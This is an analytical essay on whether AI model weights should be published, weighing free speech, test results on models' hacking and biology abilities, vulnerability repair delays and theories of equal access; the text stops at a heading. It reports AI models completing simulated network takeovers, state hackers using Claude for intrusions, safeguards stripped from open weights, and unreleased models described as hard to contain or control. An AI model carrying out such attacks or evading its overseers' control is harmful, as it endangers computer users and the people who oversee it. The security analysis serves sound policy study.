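The moral case for free speech applies strongly to reading, arguing and writing with a model. It also protects people who criticise restrictions on AI or publish evidence against them. It gives no special protection to cyberattacks, and little to publishing weights that would equip attackers. People who want to publish such weights still have an ordinary claim to liberty, so the government must show that a restriction does more good than harm. But they can't claim the near-immunity that Meiklejohn gave to public debate.

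Defenders of open weights can make a strong case that, even if the difference between opinions and means is clear in philosophy, officials will draw the line in practice, and they will have reasons to restrict too much. *On Liberty* warns that a "temporary panic" can lead ministers and judges to suppress political discussion. A government could call a model that helps dissidents hide from the police a cyberweapon, and some of the same skills might in fact be useful for both hiding and cyberattacks. People who can run their own model don't have to trust officials to draw the line fairly.

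The reply is even stronger if people come to do much of their thinking with AI. Owning a model would then be rather like owning books that nobody else can edit or take away. This is a good reason to protect open models that help people think and write, but most of that work doesn't require a model that can hack into a bank.

The strongest abilities of AI models are dual-use, so a ban on publishing dangerous models could become a ban on owning the best tools for thought. The loss would be small as long as the best permitted open model was only a few months behind the best hosted one, as Mozilla estimates open models are now. But if the law set a fixed limit on what a published model could do while hosted models kept improving, the gap would widen every year. Even if the government never banned an opinion, people who wanted to think in private would have to use increasingly inferior tools.

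## How much danger wide access adds and how much it helps defenders

Limits on published models take away some of people's privacy and independence, so a government should know how much harm those limits prevent. A model's score on a hacking test isn't enough to estimate this, because the harm also depends on what attackers already have and how quickly defenders can repair their systems.

### Measuring marginal risk

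*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing the risk from open models. A researcher names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is and how well current defences handle it, and then estimates how much the model adds to the threat. The researcher should also consider how easily defenders could respond, and state any assumptions.

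Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of novices could carry out a certain attack using a search engine, 5% using the best open model already published, and 6% using a new one. An experiment comparing the new model with the search engine would show that it triples the success rate. But publishing it adds only one percentage point, because attackers could have used the older model. Multiplying that point by the number of people likely to try and the damage each success would do gives an estimate of the expected harm from publishing.

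This method can also understate the danger. If five developers in turn each publish a model that adds one point, each release seems minor, but together they add five points. A government that compared each model only with the previous one could gradually approve a total increase it would have refused in a single release. It should also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as what novices could do with the tools of 2024.

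### How far open models trail closed ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the leading open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

The open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years' experience in security. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the seven-month figure less reliable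 because it has fewer of these networks than short tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's testers, reached a similar result and puts the model's hacking skills level with those of Opus 4.6, from February.

Later that month the two governments tested Kimi K3 together. They gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most capable American models turned an average of 20 of these into exploits that let an attacker run any code, and K3 managed none, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

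Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much closer to the closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes it as the first open model to reach that level on AISI's new, harder networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 only came close. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

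Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Nobody was defending these networks, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. Neither model completed the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already done. Still, Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to vetted users, while anyone with enough computing power can now run K3.1 Pro, which did as well in these tests. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, just under five months after Mythos 5's release on 9 June.

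Other researchers estimate somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on its index of hacking tests trailed by six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares general ability on 17 tests and finds a gap of about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One explanation for the difference is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material from public tests. AISI uses its own short tasks, so its estimate is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

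The danger can grow even if the gap stays the same. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July while the skills available to everyone have risen. A five-month lag is much less reassuring now that the best models can take over a small network unaided than it was when they could barely hack. People who favour publishing the weights of today's models can't assume that the same policy will be safe in a year.

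### What Mythos added

An attacker must find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses these skills separately, using the public evidence available in June.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index of how well models write exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

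Epoch AI couldn't tell how much Mythos Preview itself had contributed to finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, public disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that multiple AI tools had already scanned. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But recognising a flaw that somebody else has found is easier than finding it in a million lines of code.

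Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and flatly denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The Prague company he cited partly supports him, since it matched some of Anthropic's results with a cheaper model and more elaborate software around it. Its results also suggest that a rule about models alone would miss some of the danger. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Schneier leaves out these advantages, which save time for the people who check the reported flaws.

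The difference in exploit writing affects how much safeguards help. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs in a test by the security company Irregular, which required models to complete whole attacks. Opus 4.8, the model that took over when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, succeeded in 16.6%. An attacker whose requests the safeguards caught would therefore have succeeded less than half as often. Limits on a hosted service provide this benefit only until attackers can download something better than Opus 4.8.

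### Removing attack material before training

Developers of open models have tried to publish models that are worse at hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

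The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because Moonshot wanted to keep the programming skills on which hacking also depends. The weakened model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests. It also attempted every hacking task that AISI gave it, and people who hold a model's weights can remove any safeguards it does have. Leaving out dangerous material may work better in biology, because details about pathogens are less useful to the average programmer, but the hacking result is not evidence either way.

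### Attacks on record

Most of the best-documented misuse involves hosted models, partly because their developers can see it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to hack about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, discussed AI hacking largely as hypothetical in 2025 and described real semi-autonomous attacks by states in its 2026 edition.

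In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LAMEHUG, which used the Chinese open model Qwen 2.5-Coder to generate commands for searching a victim's computer and copying documents. The team suspected Russian military hackers. Hackers that skilled could have written the commands themselves, so the model probably added little to the danger. The attackers used a copy of the model on a public hosting service, which left traces. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no traces with any AI company, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that open models are safe.

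Statistics on real attacks showed no surge in the first half of 2026. Far more software flaws were being recorded than before, but the number that attackers exploited wasn't growing from year to year, according to Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws, on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many security specialists already thought the alarm over it was excessive, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users found that skilled people still had to direct such models and check their work.

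These figures count against the most dramatic predictions. They can't show what happens once everyone has such a model, because in those months only vetted users had Mythos Preview and nobody could download an equivalent. The restrictions might even have caused the quiet. Researchers would need the same statistics for the months after November to find out.

### The security experts' letter

Many computer security professionals thought the American export order of June 2026 did more harm than good. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook now at the security start-up Corridor, led an open letter asking the White House to lift the order. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter had more than 40 signatories on 14 June, including security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and more than 125 two days later.

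The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Researchers at Amazon had found that Fable 5 could be made to produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories said that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. A proof of concept can help an attacker write an exploit, but defenders also need it to understand what to repair. Stamos added that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack, and that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and ask for every flaw.

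This marginal-risk argument is a good one for Fable 5. But if older models could do the same work, defenders could fall back on them too, so they lost less than the letter implies. The complaint about defenders is stronger for Mythos 5, which could do things that other models could not, but the claim of "no real risk" is weaker there. However, Mythos 5 was already limited to vetted users, and the order cut them off without taking any tool from criminals who had never had it. The letter thus supports vetted access and a hosted service for the public more than it supports publishing weights.

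A restriction that lasts only five months still delays attackers, and defenders may be able to use that time. Some security writers nevertheless think restrictions are already pointless. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models have advanced so far that it no longer matters who may use Mythos. The same week, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was making attacks faster and larger.

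### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of what defenders do with a head start. By 22 May, six weeks after it began, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

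Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) published these totals for flaws its models had found in such software over the previous year.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
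| Known to be repaired | 629 |

More than half of the reported flaws, 3,225, went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic thinks human review is the bottleneck in the process. In May it said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair. That figure presumably covers only finished repairs, so it greatly understates the repair time if most flaws are still waiting. By November, only one reported flaw in eight had a known repair.

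Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records about two months earlier and found discrepancies. One page listed 421 repaired flaws and another listed 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws he compared as high or critical, but the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. In 18 cases, somebody had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Schneier had complained in June that almost nothing was repaired and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic has since published more detail, but outsiders still can't check most of the findings, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

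If the higher of Garrity's two counts is right, maintainers repaired about 200 flaws in those two months. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws that remained in November. The estimate is rough, since some reports will prove mistaken or trivial and Anthropic may not hear of every repair. Even so, giving more people a tool for finding flaws would by itself do little for this software. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

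Companies fix flaws faster when they are repairing their own code, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. This favours offering a hosted service to everyone, because much of the defensive benefit seems to come from models that don't need vetting. But Project Glasswing's partners found subtler flaws with Mythos, so vetted access has some additional benefit for the most important software.

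A repair also has to reach the people who use the software. Zscaler's *The Verizon DBIR Report, Project Glasswing Update Expose the Risk* (2026) cites the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of more than 22,000 data breaches. Organisations took 43 days on average to fully deal with a flaw, up from 32 the year before, and the typical organisation had 50% more critical flaws to repair. For the first time, exploiting a flaw was the most common way attackers got in.

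Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* draws on more than a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations over four years. It examined 52 well-known flaws that attackers had exploited. Organisations repaired 88% of these flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them, and attackers had a working exploit for half of them before the flaw was public. Zscaler and Qualys both sell security products, and Qualys chose only flaws that attackers had used, so readers can infer little from its figures about the many flaws that attackers ignored. The delays come from old software, small staffs and fear that a repair will break something, none of which a better AI model removes directly.

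### Whether a head start is long enough

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders. It is long enough if repairs take less time than that, counted from the day defenders get the model until users have installed the repair. Suppose open models catch up in five months. If repairs take two months, defenders finish three months before attackers can download a comparable model, but if repairs take nine, attackers have four months to use it against unrepaired systems.

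| | Repairs take 2 months | Repairs take 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Open models catch up in 4 months | 2 months to spare | 5 months of exposure |
| Open models catch up in 5 months | 3 months to spare | 4 months of exposure |
| Open models catch up in 7 months | 5 months to spare | 2 months of exposure |

Early access helps even in the right-hand column, because a nine-month repair would have left nine months of exposure if defenders and attackers had got the model on the same day. Cutting the repair time from nine months to four gains defenders five months, while extending AISI's gap from its lowest estimate to its highest gains them only three. A government that wanted safer software might therefore do better to pay maintainers than to seek a few more weeks of restriction.

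An average repair time can hide the flaws that matter. Suppose a hospital's supplier has five months to repair 100 flaws, and it repairs 95 in two months and the other five in nine. The average is under two and a half months, but an attacker needs only one of the five flaws still unrepaired after five months.

Project Glasswing gave its members a head start of almost seven months, from its launch on 7 April until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Mozilla finished its 271 repairs early in that period, but the head start was too short for much of the software that everyone shares. Two days before the weights came out, nearly nine in ten of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known repair. Some of those flaws are minor, and K3.1 Pro may not be able to find or exploit the rest.

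Fixing a flaw can help attackers. Open-source developers often publish a fix days or weeks before users receive the update, and anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. An organisation that takes 43 days to install an update is then exposed even though the flaw has been fixed. Attackers could turn fixes into exploits before AI, but it took skill that few people had.

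Supporters of open models reply that the same tools speed up defence. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk at the nonprofit SaferAI, called this overstated. He points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that extortionists can change their methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument fits companies such as Hugging Face, which have engineers ready to act, but Papadatos's objection holds for hospitals, which are among the places where attacks do the most harm.

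For hacking, a temporary restriction is easier to justify than a permanent one. Vetted access gives defenders a head start, which some of them demonstrably use. Once open models catch up, still restricting an older model mostly inconveniences honest users, and advocates of open release have the better argument about that model. The British cyber security agency expects open models to match today's best closed ones during 2027, so the next head start will also be short.

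### Biological weapons

Defending against pathogens takes longer than defending against software attacks. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes many months at best, and a government can't easily prepare one for a virus that nobody has made yet. If defence takes two years, a five-month head start still leaves people exposed for nineteen months. Restricting AI help with pathogens therefore makes sense mainly if the restriction can last.

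Making a virus takes laboratory skill as well as information, so researchers have to watch people try it to find out how much a model helps.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Everyone attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

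Measuring marginal risk requires this kind of comparison, and the trial found no clear benefit from AI. However, so few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40%, but the plausible range ran from a 25% decrease to an increase of more than 160%.

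Written tests give a more worrying result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave novices difficult biological problems to solve on a computer, with up to thirteen hours for some of them. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Most participants said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

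The two trials' results are compatible if models are much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching people to handle cells. AISI was more definite about practical help. According to DIGIT's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. This evidence all comes from 2025 models, and the best models of December 2026 are far more capable. A lack of practical skill may also be less of an obstacle for a trained biologist with bad intentions, whom neither trial studied.

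The evidence that models add to biological danger is therefore weaker than the evidence that they add to the danger of hacking, where testers have watched models complete whole attacks. But the possible harm from biology is much larger, and blocking help with it hurts the public less, because far fewer people need a model for growing viruses than for programming. A government could reasonably allow people to publish models that hack fairly well, but not models shown to be capable of guiding a novice through making a dangerous virus.

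The gap between open and frontier models in hacking isn't a reliable way to estimate the gap in biology. AISI warns that its July result doesn't carry over to other abilities, and a developer that trained mainly for programming could produce an open model that is close to the frontier in hacking but far behind in biology.

### Measurements that would change the argument

A larger laboratory trial would do the most to settle the biological question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, compared with about 76 in Active Site's trial. The trial should also include a group using the best open model already available. If people with a new model did no better than that group, releasing the new model would add little risk. If they did much better, the case for keeping its weights closed would be strong.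 Repeating the trial with trained biologists would show whether screening out novices is enough. Researchers would have to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous viruses, so some doubt would remain.

Tests of hacking need networks with working alarms and people trying to stop the attack. A model that takes over an undefended network in three attempts out of ten might fail every time against an alert security team, or it might take over the network before anyone reacts. AISI could run the same model with and without defenders, and then give the defenders a model too. If defenders with an open model usually stopped attackers with the same one, the case for open release would be much stronger.

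Investigators could also record which models attackers used, when the evidence shows this. Hosting companies could report how much misuse they detect and how they look for it, since a higher count may only mean they are looking harder. If exploited flaws become much more common in the months after a strong open model appears, and investigators find that model on seized computers, that would be better evidence of marginal risk than any laboratory score.

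Finally, Anthropic and its partners could publish repair times for all the flaws they report, including how long the unrepaired ones have been open. Statisticians could then estimate what share of flaws defenders repair within five months, using the method they use in medical trials to estimate survival rates while some patients are still alive. If the share were 95% for hospital software and 20% for volunteer projects, developers could give the hospitals' suppliers a short head start and spend the rest of their effort on paying the volunteers and adding staff to their projects.

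## What equality requires when access is also a means of harm

A head start gives some people a dangerous tool months before anyone else can have it. Everyone may gain if the first users repair software everyone relies on, but a democracy still owes an explanation to the people who have to wait. Philosophers disagree about what makes unequal shares wrong, and their answers lead to different rules for AI.

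### The same share or the same concern

In 1976, Ronald Dworkin wrote in The New York Review of Books about the University of Washington law school, which had rejected a student named DeFunis while admitting minority applicants with lower scores. Dworkin distinguished a right to equal treatment, meaning an equal share of some benefit or burden, from a right to treatment as an equal, meaning the same respect and concern as anyone else. He imagined having one dose of medicine and two children with the same disease, which was killing one and making the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the dose would give them equal chances but would not show equal concern.

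Dworkin considered treatment as an equal the more basic right. It sometimes requires equal shares. Each citizen should have one vote even if another system would produce better results, and children may have an equal claim to elementary education, because someone without it is unlikely to lead a useful life. But nobody has an equal claim to a place at law school. An admissions policy may disadvantage some applicants if the community can reasonably expect to gain more than they lose and no policy without a comparable disadvantage would achieve roughly the same gain. A school that picked a few middle-class students by lot and charged them double to pay for scholarships would fail the second condition, since it could raise the same money from all the students who can afford it.

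Anthropic's rule that only organisations may use its models for authorised break-in tests shows how these conditions apply. The rule probably makes misuse less likely, so it may meet the first condition, but a freelance tester could argue that it fails the second. If an examination and written confirmation from the client would make a freelancer as safe as a small firm, Anthropic could get the same security without excluding freelancers. Anthropic could reply that checking thousands of individuals costs too much, but it would then have to show that the expense outweighs the freelancers' loss. A novelist who can't get exploits from a model has a much weaker complaint because the novelist loses almost nothing.

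A model's general abilities are harder to classify. Today, people can manage without a frontier model, just as they can without a law degree. If employers, courts and tax offices began to assume that everyone had access to a frontier model, that access would be more like elementary education, and people without it could demand the same basic service as everyone else.

A gain to the community can't justify every exclusion. Dworkin pointed out that when Texas barred a black applicant named Sweatt from its law school in the 1940s, officials could have argued that the state's firms needed more lawyers and would hire only white ones, but he still thought the exclusion was wrong. A benefit that exists only because other people are prejudiced shouldn't count in a rule's favour. Customers' distrust of engineers born in China, for example, wouldn't justify a laboratory in refusing them access, though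 evidence that a particular applicant had passed code to a foreign army would justify refusing that applicant.

### Living at someone else's mercy

Dworkin's conditions compare gains and losses, while Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is mainly about power. Anderson sees equality as a relationship in which people don't dominate one another or live at the mercy of each other's wills, and in which each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept. She rejects the view that equality means compensating people for bad luck.

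Citizens are therefore entitled to the abilities they need to escape oppression and to take part as equals in politics, work and social life. Society doesn't owe anyone free card lessons, for example, because being bad at cards doesn't make someone oppressed. Often people need enough of something rather than the same amount as everyone else. Everyone needs an equal vote, but people need only enough literacy to get by in their society, and most don't need a doctorate.

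Most people who can't write exploits aren't oppressed by lacking that skill. But a neighbour or police officer who can break into a woman's phone has power over her. Under Anderson's theory, people therefore have a stronger claim to be protected from munitions-grade AI than to use it. The theory also implies that a government monopoly is dangerous unless judges and legislators can limit what officials do with the models.

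Two countries could divide access in the same way and still differ in how equal their citizens are. In one, a company picks 200 organisations privately and turns down a rural hospital without giving a reason. In the other, a law lists the criteria, and the same 200 organisations meet them. The hospital still doesn't qualify, but it gets a written explanation and can appeal to a tribunal. The second country is better by Anderson's standard, because the hospital doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. But the procedure is not enough if a gang can still lock the hospital's records, because patients have a strong claim to secure software even if the hospital has no right to the model.

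### Taking the tool away from everyone

One way to end an inequality is to take the benefit away from those who have it. Derek Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997) explains why this is a problem for anyone who thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. If a natural disaster left the better off as poor as everyone else, the inequality would disappear, so on this view the disaster would be in one way an improvement. So would blinding everyone who can see, without helping the blind. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

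An egalitarian can easily agree that blinding people would be wrong overall, because equality isn't the only thing that matters. The levelling down objection is that it wouldn't be good in any respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin traces the objection's appeal to the assumption that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody, and defends equality by challenging that assumption. Other egalitarians avoid the problem by objecting only to inequality that somebody has unjustly produced.

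It is hard to defend a rule that no hospital may use a model to find security flaws until every hospital can, because the rule can harm some hospitals without helping any others. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals, and only 200 have the staff to use the model. Each hospital has a 10% chance of a serious attack in a year, and the model would halve that for the 200. Under the rule, those 200 would suffer about 20 attacks a year instead of 10, and the other 800 would still suffer about 80.

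The result changes if gangs that fail at one hospital try another. Suppose half of the ten attacks that the model prevents move to the other 800 hospitals, which then suffer 85. Denying everyone the model would now spare those hospitals five attacks and add ten at the 200. The rule would still be bad, because total attacks would rise from 95 to 100, but some hospitals would benefit from it. Parfit's objection is therefore weaker when one person's advantage makes others worse off. He also accepts that equality can have good effects, such as keeping some people from falling into the power of others, and one could defend a ban on munitions-grade AI on those grounds.

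### Value that depends on what rivals have

Philosophers call something a positional good if its value to its owner depends partly on how much other people have. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, gives education as an example. A bachelor's degree helps more in getting a job when fewer other applicants have one. Removing an elite's educational advantage could therefore improve other people's chances even if they got no extra education.

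Cass describes two ways to help people at the bottom without taking anything from those at the top. An unequal system might create more good jobs for everyone, or society might make rank matter less, for instance by requiring employers to ignore qualifications the job doesn't need. Christopher Freiman concludes in *Priority and Position* that positional goods don't provide a robust reason to level down.

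AI is positional when people use it against each other, meaning that its value to each person depends on what the others have. The table shows invented results for two rivals, A and B, which might be companies or countries. Each pair of numbers gives A's result first.

| Who has the model | Attacks on each other | Defence and ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | +6, −8 | +5, −1 |
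| Only B | −8, +6 | −1, +5 |
| Both | −2, −2 | +4, +4 |

An attacker gains 6 and its victim loses 8, because attacks destroy more than they capture. Each side therefore wants the model for attack, whatever the other does. If B lacks the model, A gains 6 with it and 0 without it, and if B has it, A loses 2 with it and 8 without it. But both sides are worse off when both have it than when neither does. This is the usual argument for arms control, which works only if each side can check that the other has given up the weapon.

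When the model is used for defence and ordinary work, its user gains 5 and the rival loses 1 in business, so both sides gain if both have it. If only A has the model, taking away these uses would leave A worse off by 5 and B better off by only 1. Taking away A's ability to attack would spare B a loss of 8. Equality is therefore a good reason to remove one side's attack tools, but a poor reason to remove its tools for defence and ordinary work.

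The best result in the table is 4 for each side, when both have the model for everything except attack. Safeguards on a hosted service aim for that result but can't fully achieve it, because the skill is dual-use. If the uses can't be separated, each side gets 2 when both have the model, which is still better than neither having it. But if the loss from being attacked were 14 instead of 8, each side would have a net loss of 4, and both would be better off if neither had the model. Equal access is therefore easier to defend for hacking than for help with pathogens, where an attack could do far more harm and the attacker might gain little.

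The table leaves out retaliation, which might deter both sides from attacking. It also leaves out defence. If both sides use the model to repair their software, an attacker gains less and a victim loses less. Repairs make it less important to be ahead, as better hiring rules do in education. They also protect people who have no model.

### Agents that compete for their users

Many people will use AI through agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, a paper first posted in 2025, divide unequal access to agents into three parts: whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. (One of the four authors works at Google DeepMind, which develops agents.)

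Earlier digital divides were mostly about who had a useful tool. According to Sharp and colleagues, agents are different because a user can delegate work to many of them at once and because they may compete directly. A landlord's agents might negotiate with thousands of tenants at the same time. A tenant with her own agent could compare rents and spot a bad contract, but she might still lose to the landlord's better agent. A legal right to use an agent does little for someone who can't afford one or doesn't know how to instruct it.

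Having more agents can make up for lower quality, up to a point. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results on complex tasks, especially hard ones. But very similar agents tend to repeat each other's work, so the benefit of adding more can fall sharply. A company with 10,000 copies of one agent may therefore have less than 10,000 times the advantage of a person with one.

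If good agents become cheap, they could also reduce inequality by helping poor people claim benefits, fill in forms and get advice that only the rich can now afford. Sharp and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger, and say that much of this inequality is still unmeasured. They suggest comparing free and paid agents on standard tasks, and recording who uses agents by income and region. Until someone does that, the paper is better evidence of how inequality might arise than of how large it is.

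One remedy they discuss is "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones. A government could provide the agent itself or pay for a private one. Like Anderson's standard for literacy, this guarantees everyone enough rather than an equal amount. But where agents compete, how much is enough depends on how good the other side's agent is. A tenant's basic agent might be fine for checking a contract this year but useless in a negotiation with the landlord's agent next year, so the government would have to keep raising the minimum or limit what landlords' agents may do.

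A right to an agent of this kind would not include munitions-grade abilities, such as developing software exploits, because people don't need them for tasks like claiming a pension.

### Whether access will limit political participation

In the opinion article *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), Lauri Lovén, a computer scientist at the University of Oulu, argues that the principle of one person, one vote assumes that citizens bring roughly equal mental capacity to a decision. If that capacity comes to depend on which model a citizen can run, access to frontier models becomes a "gating factor on effective political participation".

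Voters have always differed greatly in education and free time, yet democracies give them equal votes, so the case for equal votes probably doesn't depend on voters having similar abilities. Anderson gives a better justification for them, that citizens have equal moral worth whatever their talents. Equal votes would therefore still be justified if some voters had much better AI models than others.

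Lovén's conclusion is more persuasive about what happens between elections. A lobbying firm with hundreds of strong agents could study every clause of a bill and send a detailed reply to every public consultation, while a tenants' group with a weak model might miss the clause that matters. Sharp and colleagues worry that organised groups could overwhelm consultations in this way. Lovén does not measure the effect, and better consultation rules might reduce it more cheaply than giving everyone a frontier model. For example, officials could judge submissions by their evidence rather than their number.

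Lovén would spread control by treating models and the computing power to train them as shared infrastructure. He thinks open weights, computing on local devices, publicly run computing centres and national AI systems are all needed, but that none is enough on its own. They also create new gatekeepers. A public computing centre, for instance, may free researchers from investors, but somebody still has to decide whose project runs first. Open weights without public computing power mostly help people who own chips, and if a public centre offers only closed models, whoever runs it becomes the gatekeeper.

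### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Some of the strongest models may never reach the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were far stronger than anything on sale and hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models.

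OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The sources were describing private debates, so their accounts are evidence of what staff fear but don't measure what the models can do.

The gap in access would be widest if a company kept a model for its own use. Outsiders, including competitors and perhaps the government, could not use it at all, while the company could use it to write software, design drugs or build a stronger model. Under vetting, a bank or a hospital supplier can at least apply, and the public can use a similar model with safeguards.

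Under Dworkin's conditions, denying the public access to the model could be justified if releasing it would be dangerous enough, but that danger wouldn't justify letting the company profit from it without limit. Withholding the model while sharing its results, such as repairs and new drugs, would often be just as safe and create less inequality.

Anderson's theory supports a more serious complaint, that if a few hundred employees control a model that can break into almost any computer, everyone else is at their mercy, however well those employees behave. Giving the model to the public wouldn't solve this, because it would put people at the mercy of criminals too. Giving outsiders the power to inspect the model and stop its use would help more. Locking the model away unused, or not training it, would also remove the company's power over others, so this levelling down would not be pointless.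 But the public would lose whatever good the model might have done.

### Whether a democracy may favour its own citizens

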